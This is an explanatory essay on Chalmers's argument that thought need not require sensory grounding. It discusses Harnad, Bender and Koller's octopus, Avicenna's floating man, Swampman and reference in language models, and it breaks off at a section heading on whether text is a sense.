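# Chalmers on whether thought requires sensory grounding

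## The argument that language models cannot think because they lack senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers considers whether a being that had never seen, heard or felt anything could think. He wrote the paper as his presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association. He argues that such a being could think in principle, though it could not have some kinds of thoughts. If he is right, the lack of senses does not by itself stop a language model from thinking or understanding. He does not argue that language models do think.

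A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it guesses the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal connections when the guess is poor. After enough corrections, it can write fluently and answer questions. A "pure" language model takes in and produces only text, while a multimodal model also processes images, sound or signals from a body.

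Philosophers debated whether thought requires the senses long before computers existed. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume traced every simple idea to an earlier impression. Plato and Descartes held that the intellect can work without the senses. The dispute took its present form in 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything.

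### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad 1990) addresses the view, then prominent in artificial intelligence, that thinking consists in manipulating symbols according to rules. Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, which explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape. People can read the resulting strings as statements about horses or bank balances, but they supply that meaning themselves, much as the words in a book mean something only because readers already know what words mean. Harnad asks how symbols could mean something to the system itself, without depending on anyone else's interpretation.

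Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary. Suppose you want to learn Chinese as a second language and have only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You look up one string of characters, find another, look that one up, and never learn what any of them means. Harnad thought this was hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient languages by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Now suppose you have no first language and must learn Chinese from the same dictionary. Harnad thought this was impossible, and he held that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces a task of this kind. He added in a footnote that the learner would do no better with all of Chinese literature, including computer programs. The claim that more text does not help is thus thirty years older than the language models people now apply it to.

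Harnad also thought the problem could be solved by a hybrid machine in which the senses supply the meaning of a basic vocabulary. A horse casts a shape on your retina, and an internal copy of that shape (an "iconic representation") lets you tell this horse from another one. Such copies are too numerous and blend into one another too smoothly to identify the thing as a horse. To do that, you need a filter that keeps only the features separating horses from mules, donkeys and so on. Harnad called this a "categorical representation", and proposed that neural networks could learn such filters from examples with feedback. The word "horse" then names whatever passes the filter. Once "horse" and "stripes" have their meaning in this way, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description. Harnad therefore required sensory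 grounding, meaning a connection through the senses that gives words their meaning, only for a stock of elementary words, from which the other words inherit it.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a later paper on the same issue, points out that Harnad's argument was directed only at symbolic AI. Ten years before Harnad, the philosopher John Searle had made a broader argument that also covers neural networks. In his Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book and understands none of them. Language models are neural networks, and Harnad even listed it as an advantage of networks that the grounding problem does not arise for them. But this exemption probably does not cover language models, because the networks he had in mind learned from the shapes that objects cast on a sensor. A pure language model receives only symbols, which puts it in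 the same position as the learner with the dictionary. Harnad also confined the problem to models of the mind. If a symbol system did everything people wanted from it, he saw no reason to require that its symbols have any meaning of their own.

### The octopus on the cable

By 2020 researchers were describing models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 as understanding language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published that year, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a few definitions and a story to argue that this was a confusion.

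Form, in their usage, is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or a signer's hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as passing on information or getting someone to open a window, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between form and intent, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. It consists of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

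Since the same words can serve many purposes, Bender and Koller add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression e with its conventional meaning s, the part that stays constant across uses. A listener gets from e to s by knowing the language, and from s to a guess at the speaker's intent i by knowing something about the speaker and the situation. A language model trains only on samples of E. Bender and Koller claim that these samples, however many there are, do not contain enough information to learn either relation.

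In the thought experiment, two fluent English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands, where earlier visitors have left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable. A and B use them to type messages to each other. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, who can neither visit nor observe the islands, taps the cable and follows their exchanges. O knows no English at first but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

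While A wants only small talk, O gets by, because those replies need little more than coherence. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how B got on with it. O has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with any object. At best, O can recall how B replied to messages with similar words and send "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she makes sense of it herself. Finally, an angry bear comes after A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O must fail here, because a useful answer requires mapping words onto things in the world and reasoning about those things. A would discover the deception if she had time. They put the bear question to a public demonstration of GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!", though models released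 a few years later give sensible advice.

The obvious objection is that O might learn to respond convincingly if it listened for long enough. Bender and Koller reply that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. This reply is weaker than the rest of their case because it assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise, even though they have already allowed that O generalises across words that occur in similar contexts. The octopus thought experiment cannot settle how far such generalising can go.

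### Two premises, and the people who are supposed to hold them

Chalmers cites two other pairs of critics. In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020, published in a journal in 2023), the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argue that word meanings need grounding in perception and action. They also argue that the language models of the time tie words too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to the desires, goals and beliefs that people express with them. In the 2022 magazine essay *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that a system trained on language alone will never come near human intelligence, because language carries only a small part of what humans know.

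From this literature Chalmers draws one argument:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. One could deny the first by counting textual input as a kind of sense. One could also accept the conclusion for pure language models but deny that it applies to multimodal ones. Chalmers focuses mostly on the second premise, a version of what he calls the sense-thought thesis. If that premise is false, the argument fails for every AI system without senses, including one with no input at all.

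The argument is tidier than anything its supposed proponents wrote, and Bender and Koller's position fits it least well. They argue that the training data lacks any sign of what the words are about or what speakers want to do with them, and the senses are only one possible source of that information. They do mention Harnad's problem by name, and they write, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that a system trained only on form "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world". At a debate in New York in March 2023, Chalmers simplified their position further. On a slide from *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he attributed to them the view that language models lack *sensory* grounding and have no meaning or understanding.

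On Bender and Koller's account, sensory input is not enough for meaning, and for Java at least it is not needed. Two further thought experiments in the octopus paper illustrate this. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller say it will fail because nothing in its training connected the code to its results. Sight would not help it, but a list of inputs and outputs would. They concede that the unit tests in real code (short checks stating what a program ought to return) already give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs. It has something like sight, but it still cannot say how many dogs in a picture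 are jumping, because nothing has linked the words to the pictures.

The octopus example also gives the second premise little support. O has a body and presumably has senses. O certainly thinks, since in the story it forms hypotheses about words and plots to impersonate B, but it doesn't grasp what English words refer to. If the story works, it shows that a thinker can predict the sentences of a language without understanding them, not that thought itself requires senses. Bender and Koller could therefore grant that a being without senses might think, and still hold that training on text will never produce one that understands English. To answer them, Chalmers needs to do more than refute the second premise. He also needs to argue that language can be understood without senses beyond the linguistic input itself, which he does later in the address.

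The other two pairs are also a loose fit. Lake and Murphy ask whether language models could serve as theories of how people represent word meanings, and they say that many engineering applications don't need models to resemble people in this way. They list five things such a theory must explain. Two of these, describing a scene in view and carrying out an instruction, involve perception or action. The other three are choosing words to suit a goal, making sense of a new phrase such as "apartment dog" and changing one's beliefs when told something, and they have no obvious tie to the senses. Chalmers can fairly point out that Lake and Murphy extend the demand for grounding to AI systems as well as humans, but a system might be a poor model of human word meaning and still think.

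Browning and LeCun do not conclude that language models cannot think. They grant that learning to predict text brings "some genuine understanding", and they see little point in restricting the use of that word. But they consider the understanding shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon of a course, because much of what people know takes the form of images or practical skill, which language captures poorly. Chalmers agrees that a thinker without senses would miss some things, but he disagrees with them about how much.

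Chalmers acknowledges that the critics make "various different claims", and he presents the two premises as one version of a view they share, that without grounding in the world a model's ability to think, mean or understand is "deeply limited if not absent altogether". The two-premise argument is for the stronger claim, that the ability is absent. This claim is easier to attack, since a single possible thinker without senses would refute it. Such an example would not refute the claim that the ability is deeply limited. Answering that claim requires some account of what a thinker without senses could and could not think, together with evidence about actual models.

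### The address and its aim

Chalmers gave the talk "Can a Large Language Model Think?" on 6 January 2023 at the division's 119th meeting, in Montreal. The printed text is later than the talk, because it discusses test results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, and cites a paper from August. Chalmers published it in the association's *Proceedings and Addresses* for 2023 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in August 2024. An audio recording of the talk is on the Blog of the APA under *2023 Eastern Division Presidential Address*.

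Chalmers calls his case "more of a brisk overview than a decisive argument" and hopes at least to set opponents a challenge. He does not take up many other arguments against machine thought. Some apply to all AI, such as the arguments that thought requires biology or that Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems show that no computer could match human reasoning. Others hold that language models in particular lack consciousness, have no communicative intent, or are "stochastic parrots", Bender and her co-authors' phrase for systems that string likely words together without regard to meaning. One could accept the whole address and still deny, on any of these grounds, that language models think.

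Chalmers cites the octopus paper itself for the argument from communicative intent. He in effect divides the paper in two, answering the part about connection to the world and setting aside the part about intent. This division might conflict with the paper's own definitions, under which an intent is what links a form to something outside language. By those definitions, a model with no access to intents has no connection to the world either.

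## Whether a thinker without senses is possible

Chalmers opposes the sense-thought thesis, which he states as the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. More exactly, the thesis is that, necessarily, anyone who has a thought at a given moment has the capacity to sense at that moment or had it earlier. "Necessarily" extends the claim to every possible thinker. Because the thesis requires only a capacity, a person lying in a dark and silent room is not a counterexample. Thinking here covers acts such as judging and wondering as well as lasting states such as beliefs and desires, and Chalmers mostly uses judging as his example.

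Most of the historical debate was about humans. Aristotle and Aquinas held that humans cannot think without senses but that angels can. Chalmers concentrates on the broader thesis that thought requires senses in any thinker, because a claim about humans alone has no bearing on machines. This makes much of the psychological evidence less relevant, since facts about how human brains form concepts cannot by themselves establish what all other thinkers must be like.

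In this form the thesis is past-directed. It allows that someone who has lost every sense can still think, because she once had them. Others prefer a present-directed version, on which a thinker must currently have either senses or "quasi-sensory" capacities such as visual imagery, which usually come from the senses but can outlast them. To separate the two versions, Chalmers uses a kind of case from a 1966 article by the philosopher Peter Unger. A woman has lost all her senses but still thinks and forms mental images, and an exact duplicate of her present self comes into existence from nothing. The duplicate has never been able to sense, so on the past-directed version she cannot think, even though her inner workings match those of a woman who can. Anyone who finds this hard to believe can adopt the present-directed version, on which the duplicate can think because she has imagery. Chalmers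 is willing to argue against either version.

Chalmers finds three strands in the ordinary notion of sensing: *input* from the outside world, a rich kind of conscious *experience*, and a distinctive kind of *representation*, which is analog or iconic. Such a representation varies with the thing it represents, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. Seeing a tree normally involves all three strands, but each can be missing. Imagery needs no input, unconscious perception has no experience, and a digital sensor has no analog representation. Chalmers stipulates that any one of the three is enough. This helps his opponents, because a broader definition of sensing makes it harder to find a thinker without senses. He also counts the bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, but not introspection, at least to begin with.

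### Pure thinkers and the floating man

Chalmers uses "pure thinker" for a being that can think but has never been able to sense, and that also lacks quasi-sensory capacities such as imagery. If such a being is possible, both versions of the thesis are false. The name might suggest something exalted, but Chalmers says "mere thinker" would do equally well.

No human thinker without senses is known. Helen Keller, who is sometimes mentioned as an example, could touch, taste and smell, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses at all, including bodily ones, would never learn to think. That would show that a human brain needs stimulation to develop, but it would not rule out a different sort of thinker that doesn't need it.

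The classic example of something close to a pure thinker is the floating man, or flying man, described by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina). Avicenna asks the reader to imagine coming into being all at once, fully formed, with veiled eyes, floating in air too still to feel, and with limbs spread so that no part of the body touches another. He thinks this man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had a hand, a heart or a brain. On a common reading, Avicenna wants to show that the self is distinct from the body. Chalmers is interested in the more modest point that the man has a thought while sensing nothing.

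The floating man is still an imperfect example of a thinker without senses. His eyes would see if the veil were removed, and his limbs would feel each other if they touched. He therefore has the capacity to sense, so his case is consistent with the sense-thought thesis. He might also feel his heartbeat or the position of his arms, and he might have imagery. At most, the case suggests that thinking doesn't depend on *using* one's senses. Chalmers mentions that one could try to extend this conclusion to the capacity itself by arguing that thought cannot depend on a capacity that has never been exercised, but he does not develop the argument.

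A modern variant is even further from what Chalmers needs. In *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, Almotahari quotes a 1975 passage in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines herself anaesthetised and floating in a tank of tepid water, resolving never to let this happen again. She has had senses all her life and has only temporarily lost the use of them.

### The argument from conceivability

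Since no actual case will do, Chalmers argues from an imagined one. Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake* describes an AI system that gradually wakes up and begins to think without having any senses. Sawyer's system may hear voices in its head, which would be a kind of imagery, but one can remove these from the story. To keep the case simple, Chalmers suggests a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He leaves out geometry, which might require some grasp of space that only perception can give. The argument then runs:

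1. A being that thinks about arithmetic and has never had senses or imagery is conceivable at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to deny either that it is conceivable on reflection or that its being conceivable shows it to be possible.
3. No proposed defeater is convincing.
4. So such a being is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

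One arithmetical thinker is enough, because the thesis is about all thought. How much else such a being could think is a separate matter.

Chalmers had used a simpler argument of this kind in *Consciousness and Thought*, a set of slides for a 2008 conference. There he introduced "Thinko", a mathematical thinker with no sensory experience, to show that the conscious experience of thinking is something over and above sensory experience. In this version, the second step was simply that if Thinko is conceivable, Thinko is possible. He listed three ways of resisting the argument: deny that Thinko is conceivable, accept this but deny that Thinko is possible, or dismiss Thinko as irrelevant to humans. The last response is not available against the 2023 argument, because its thesis concerns all thinkers. That argument's exception for defeaters leaves room for the other two.

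### The search for a defeater

Chalmers thinks the most important kind of defeater is a hidden essence of thinking. Scientists might discover that every clear case of thinking involves some underlying state T, and that T requires senses. They could then conclude that thinking is T, much as chemists concluded that water is H₂O. A Martian or a machine that seemed to think without T would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

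He replies that the concept of thinking is not so closely tied to humans. He holds that a being that meets every requirement contained in the concept is thinking, whatever its underlying workings. Even if that is wrong, he adds, a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. This fallback allows that the machine may not strictly be thinking, but denies that this matters much. It works only if a schminker's inner states are about things in the way human thoughts are. Some philosophers hold theories of content (of what makes a thought about one thing rather than another) on which a schminker's states would not be about things in that way.

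Chalmers also argues that nobody has found a good candidate for T, and he examines five views that might supply one. Strong concept empiricism is the view that every concept consists at least partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended it for humans, including for mathematical concepts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Barsalou proposes that the brain stores the perceptual, motor and emotional states that occur when a person meets a dog, and partly replays them when the person later thinks about dogs. Chalmers finds this plausible for *red* and much less so for *two*. He cites a critique by Edouard Machery and a 2023 review by Barbara Kaup and colleagues. He takes the review to show a current consensus that human thought uses both sensory representations and "amodal" ones,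 which belong to no particular sense, and that the evidence strongly favours the amodal kind for mathematics.

This consensus is less settled than Chalmers suggests. Mahon (2015) defends amodal concepts as a reasonable alternative that fits the existing data, but the encyclopedia entry also cites Barsalou for the opposing view that there is little if any compelling evidence for amodal symbols in the human brain. Chalmers doesn't need to win this dispute, because even if every human concept had a sensory basis, this would do little to rule out a different kind of system whose concepts had none. He also points out that Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts.

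Strong externalism is the view that every thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued that thoughts about *water* do. On a planet where the liquid in the rivers was a different compound, XYZ, people might use the word "water" just as we do, but their thoughts would be about XYZ. Tyler Burge argued that even a concept like *two* can depend on the surroundings, when a person defers to better-informed speakers about what the word means. Chalmers accepts both arguments, but neither rules out that a being who has no senses and defers to nobody could think that two plus two is four.

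Some philosophers argue that strong externalism is false as well as unproven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a 2002 argument by Terence Horgan and John Tienson that what it is like to have certain thoughts is enough to give them their content, and that what it is like depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. One of their examples is the belief that there are more than ten Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two). If they are right, the content of some thoughts does not depend on the environment. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye would deny that experience depends only on what goes on inside the thinker, because they explain what an experience is like by what it represents, and explain what it represents by the environment.

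Chalmers deals briefly with the remaining three views. On the strong extended mind thesis, all thinking consists partly of active connections to tools such as notebooks. He and Andy Clark gave the best-known argument that *some* thinking is like this, but their argument compared a process outside the head with a similar one inside, so it presupposed that some thinking happens entirely inside. On the strong embodied and enactive theses, all thinking depends on the body or on motor action. Against these, Chalmers cites recent reviews that favour weaker claims, and he adds that arithmetic may require mental action but hardly requires the ability to move.

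Each of the five views has a weak form, about some thoughts, and a strong form, about all of them. Chalmers holds that the arguments and experiments support only the weak forms, which are compatible with the possibility of a pure thinker, and he suspects that the same will be true of other candidate views. The strong forms may still be true, and their lack of support counts against them only because step 2 puts the burden of proof on those who deny that pure thinkers are possible. He describes his own arguments as quick and "far from conclusive", having presented the address as a brisk overview, and allows that someone might yet discover a hidden essence connecting at least human thought to the senses.

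### From conceivable to possible

In 1700 anyone could have imagined water that contained no hydrogen, but if water is H₂O, such water was as impossible then as it is now. Step 2 is meant to allow for this, since the discovery that water is H₂O counts as a defeater. But nobody had made that discovery in 1700, so someone applying Chalmers's rule then would have found no defeater and wrongly concluded that water without hydrogen was possible. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the knowledge available when someone applies it, and the science of thought is young. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it remarkable how little anyone understands about abstract concepts on either the sensory or the amodal approach, and number concepts are abstract.

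Critics of Avicenna raised a similar problem. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, describes the common charge that Avicenna and Descartes both commit the "masked man" fallacy, which is like concluding that Peter Parker is not Spiderman because one can be aware of Peter Parker without being aware of Spiderman. Chalmers avoids this charge because he only needs the floating man to think, not to be distinct from his body. But his argument faces a related objection, that being able to think about thinking without thinking about the senses doesn't show that thinking could occur without them.

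Avicenna may have had a principle that blocks the objection. In *The Thought Experimental Method*, Adamson and Benevich (2018) read him as holding that anyone who understands and considers an essence will be clear about all the properties that make it up. If that were true, thinking could have no hidden essence, and anyone who understood it would notice if it needed senses. Almotahari rejects this reading and doubts that Avicenna was reasoning about possibilities. On Almotahari's account, the floating man draws attention to a capacity ordinary people actually have to know themselves directly, in a way that gives them no knowledge of their bodies.

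Chalmers relies on something close to the principle when he says that whatever meets the requirements of the concept of thinking really thinks. If he is right, thinking differs from water, and the example from 1700 is not a problem. But he presents this claim as his own view and supports it with little more than the observation that Martians could think in a way very different from ours. He gives little reason to change their mind to a reader who believes that thinking might turn out to have a surprising nature.

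### Swampman

One well-known proposal locates that nature in the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp form, by chance, an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks philosophy with them, and nobody notices a difference. On Davidson's own theory, Swampman has no thoughts because he lacks the history that would give his states content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

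Swampman has working eyes and ears from his first moment, so he has the capacity to sense that the sense-thought thesis requires. Davidson's theory still denies him thoughts because it also requires past interaction with the world, which a pure thinker has not had either.

Defenders of teleological theories reach the same verdict about Swampman for a different reason. They hold that a mental state gets its content from biological functions, which on the standard versions come from a history of selection. The heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved earlier hearts for pumping blood. Swampman has no ancestors, so on this view his parts have no functions and his brain states have no content. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of such a theory, writes that Davidson worried about Swampman's lack of past interaction with the world, while she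 was more concerned with his lack of an evolutionary history.

The difference matters because a pure thinker lacks involvement with the world by definition but need not lack a history of selection. Several teleological theorists count learning as a source of functions. A process that kept whatever internal states led to correct proofs, and discarded the rest, might then give those states a function and perhaps a content. (*The Vector Grounding Problem* draws on a theory of this family in discussing language models.)

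Whether these theories exclude thinkers with no history depends on how their defenders respond to the widespread conviction that Swampman would think. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which this problem was the main thing keeping the author's colleagues from accepting such a theory. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that the conviction is natural but false, like the belief that there could be water without H₂O. If they are right, thinking has a hidden essence of the kind that Chalmers says nobody has found, except that it lies in the thinker's history. David Papineau argued in 2001 that the theory describes thinkers in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman might think without any selected states. He has since given up this position. By the same reasoning, a merely possible pure thinker might also think without such states.

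Other theorists drop the requirement of a history. Bence Nanay ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever its ancestors did. Prinz does something similar in his theory of content, which Artiga (2012) discusses. For Prinz, a concept means *dog* partly because dogs would cause it to occur in nearby possible situations. Swampman can meet this condition, because his eyes would respond if a dog walked past, but a pure thinker cannot, because a dog could not affect it.

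Chalmers does not mention Davidson, Swampman or teleological theories. He comes closest to an answer when he discusses strong externalism, and in a footnote on Unger's duplicate, where he grants that strong externalists may deny that she thinks. His choice of arithmetic helps him more than either passage. A causal theorist can explain a thought about dogs by its connection to dogs, but the number two and addition are abstract and cannot cause anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, this is why their defenders typically claim only that the right causal connection is sufficient for content, not that it is necessary, and leave logic and mathematics to some other explanation. One suggestion is that such concepts get their content from their role in reasoning, so that "plus" means addition because of how the thinker infers with it. Chalmers was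 drawn to this view of logical and mathematical concepts in his 2008 slides.

If each term gets its meaning from its relations to other terms, the problem of Harnad's Chinese dictionary returns, because it is hard to see how any term comes to mean something in the first place. A defender can reply that arithmetic is different from Chinese. Someone who counts, adds and proves theorems correctly, and can tell a good proof from a bad one, arguably does everything that thinking about numbers involves. It is much less clear that following rules of inference could ever be enough for thinking about horses. If the reply is sound, a pure thinker is possible and the sense-thought thesis is false. Chalmers needs a reply like this, but he offers no theory of content in the address and leaves the reply for others to defend.

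## What can be thought without senses, and what language adds

A mind confined to arithmetic would miss nearly everything people think about, so Chalmers asks how much more a being without senses could think. He considers a pure thinker, which receives nothing from outside, and then a "pure thinker/talker", which can also understand and produce language. Words don't reach a pure thinker/talker through hearing, sight or touch. They arrive through some digital channel, as in a language model, or through something like telepathy. His verdicts are roughly these:

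| Concepts | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Number and logic | Yes, though geometry is doubtful | Yes, and it can learn results from others |
| Self and mind | Yes | Yes, and it may learn that others are conscious |
| Cause and law | Yes, enough to frame hypotheses | Yes, and it can learn actual scientific laws |
| Space and time | Space as mathematics only; time perhaps from the succession of its thoughts | Much the same, with some help from other speakers |
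| Red and loud | At best their place in a structure | Partial grasp, through people who see and hear |
| Bodily skills | Some theory, no know-how | More theory, no know-how |
| "This" and "that" | Its own thoughts, if it can introspect | Also the words it receives, and things other speakers point out |
| Obama and water | Only by description | Yes, through the words "Obama" and "water" |

### What a pure thinker has and lacks

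The verdicts in the first three rows depend on whether two thinkers who are alike inside could still differ in what a concept picks out, as with "water" on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth, and on whether grasping the concept requires a particular experience. Chalmers finds it hard to make a case that either is true of *and*, *exist*, *I*, *judge*, *cause* and *truth*. A pure thinker could then think "I think, therefore I am". It would plausibly need introspection to be justified in believing that it thinks, but arguably not to have the thought.

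A pure thinker could also think about things other than itself, for example that another thinker exists, or that something causes its thoughts. With introspection, it could notice which thoughts follow which and look for the best explanation. Chalmers imagines it developing a small empirical science of its own thinking. Without introspection, it could still speculate about the world, but it would have little evidence. In a 2005 article on Descartes, the philosopher Catherine Wilson described a soul without a body as "almost nothing", capable at most of imageless thought and intellectual memory. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but thinks Wilson underrates how much it could think.

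The concepts in the lower rows seem to depend on perception. Part of the ordinary concept of space comes from how space appears to us, and a pure thinker could have only the mathematical part. It also could not think of a cup in front of it as "that cup", because it could not perceive the cup.

For *red*, Chalmers relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black and white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour. When she first leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Jackson used the story to argue that some facts are not physical, while Chalmers uses it to illustrate partial understanding. Inside the room, Mary can correctly say that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to green, but she does not fully grasp what red is.

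Mary's partial grasp of red has two possible sources, deference and structure. She defers by using "red" for whatever people with colour vision use it for. Structure is the pattern of similarities and differences among the colours. A pure thinker has only structure, because it has nobody to defer to. A pure thinker/talker has both, but it still has less to go on than Mary, who has seen greys and knows what it is like for one shade to be lighter than another.

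Chalmers suggests that Mary's ignorance might make little practical difference. If she were an ideal reasoner, it isn't clear that seeing red would let her answer any question she couldn't answer before, though it might make some hard questions easier for an ordinary person. Someone who thinks Mary learns a new fact will object that she can now answer at least one new question, namely what it is like to see red.

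### Newman's objection

Chalmers concludes that pure thinkers would be "largely *structuralist* thinkers", at least about everything outside the mind. His structural concepts are those of logic and mathematics, and metaphysical, causal and semantic concepts such as *object*, *law* and *reference*. A pure thinker can use these to suppose that there are three quantities related by certain laws, without any idea of what the quantities are like in themselves. Structural realists in the philosophy of science think physics describes the world in much this way.

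In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to an earlier form of structuralism, Bertrand Russell's. Suppose a theory consists of the claim that there are three things, a, b and c, and a relation R that holds between a and b, between b and c, and between no other pair. In mathematics any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so R is just {(a, b), (b, c)}. We can let a be a teapot, b a shoe and c the Moon, and the theory is true of them. It is equally true of any other three things in any order, so we learn from it only that at least three things exist. A more elaborate structure would only require more things. If a pure thinker's hypotheses about the world are like this, they are almost empty.

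Chalmers does not discuss Newman in the address, but his list of structural concepts suggests a first reply. A theory that requires R to be causation rules out the made-up relation, because teapots don't cause shoes. This reply works only if the thinker's concept of cause already picks out causation. Otherwise a critic can raise the same objection again by letting "cause" stand for whatever set of pairs makes the theory true.

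In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, a supplement to his 2012 book *Constructing the World*, Chalmers accepts that a theory is nearly vacuous if all its non-logical terms get their reference from descriptions. Something other than the thinker's beliefs must therefore help determine what some terms refer to. One candidate is the role a term plays in inference. He also suggests that a few primitive concepts might get their reference in some simpler way, and that descriptions could then fix the reference of many of the others.

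Chalmers develops this into a two-tier theory in his 2021 lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. The first tier consists of simple contents, such as those of perception, which connect the mind to the world. The second consists of more complex contents, which come from inference. He thinks inference alone would leave "rampant indeterminacies", because one could swap the contents of many representations without changing any of the inferences between them.

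This answer creates a difficulty for pure thinkers because they mostly lack the first tier. Chalmers says this in the address, except possibly for the concepts of consciousness and thought. A pure thinker might therefore be able to start securely from its own thoughts and pick out something in the world as "the cause of this thought". But its concept of cause would still need to be about causation, and the concept's role in inference would have to ensure that with little help from the first tier. The lecture gives some reason to doubt that this role could do that.

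Newman's objection applies to all structuralism, including structuralism about human physics, and it doesn't show that the missing ingredient must be sensory. But it is more serious for a pure thinker than for people, who can rely on perception. Arithmetic arguably avoids the objection, since any series of things with the right structure will serve as the numbers. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Chalmers's counterexample to the sense-thought thesis, but it casts doubt on his claim that a pure thinker could also have detailed hypotheses about the world.

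### How text could reach Obama

Language gives a thinker a connection to the world that does not depend on description. Suppose a pure thinker/talker receives sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" and begins to use the name. Chalmers holds that it can then think about Obama, much as people think about someone they know only from newspapers. Obama is part of the reason his name appears in the text, and other speakers link him to the thinker.

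The idea comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People give someone a name, others learn the name from them, and a later speaker who uses it refers to that person even if most of what the speaker believes about the person is false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, which Chalmers cites as a 2023 preprint. In one of their examples, Luke reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though he knows nothing else about either man. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model's words might refer in the same way, because the words it trains on have histories that connect them to things.

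Chalmers adds a version of Putnam's story. Two physically identical pure thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, receive and produce the same sentences about "water". The one on Earth refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ, because those are the liquids the speakers around them talk about. If this is right, the learner with Harnad's dictionary might be missing something that is neither in the dictionary nor in the learner's own head.

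Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history is not enough to settle what it refers to. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ, because only H₂O played a part in the word's history. But wherever there was water there was also oxygen, so the word's history involves both, and something else must explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Deference to chemists doesn't settle this, because even chemists use the word for different things in different experiments. Ostertag also points out that Kripke's own account requires more than a causal chain, since someone who picks up a name must *intend* to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from.

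These objections affect Chalmers's imagined thinker less than they affect actual models. A pure thinker/talker thinks by definition, so nothing obvious prevents it from intending to use "Obama" as others do, or from understanding that water is a liquid and oxygen a gas. Whether a language model has intentions is part of the dispute. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models from referring if they can have intentions or if reference does not require deference. Chalmers says only that if language models can refer at all, what they refer to could depend on their surroundings. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, from an internalist position.

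A pure thinker/talker also understands language by definition. If such a being is possible, understanding does not require senses beyond the linguistic input. Bender and Koller deny that anything could *acquire* that understanding by training on text, and the possibility of a pure thinker/talker would not show that they are wrong. The causal chain answers part of their challenge by explaining how a word learned from text could be connected to something outside the text. It leaves open what else a learner must do to understand the word.

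### Whether text is a sense

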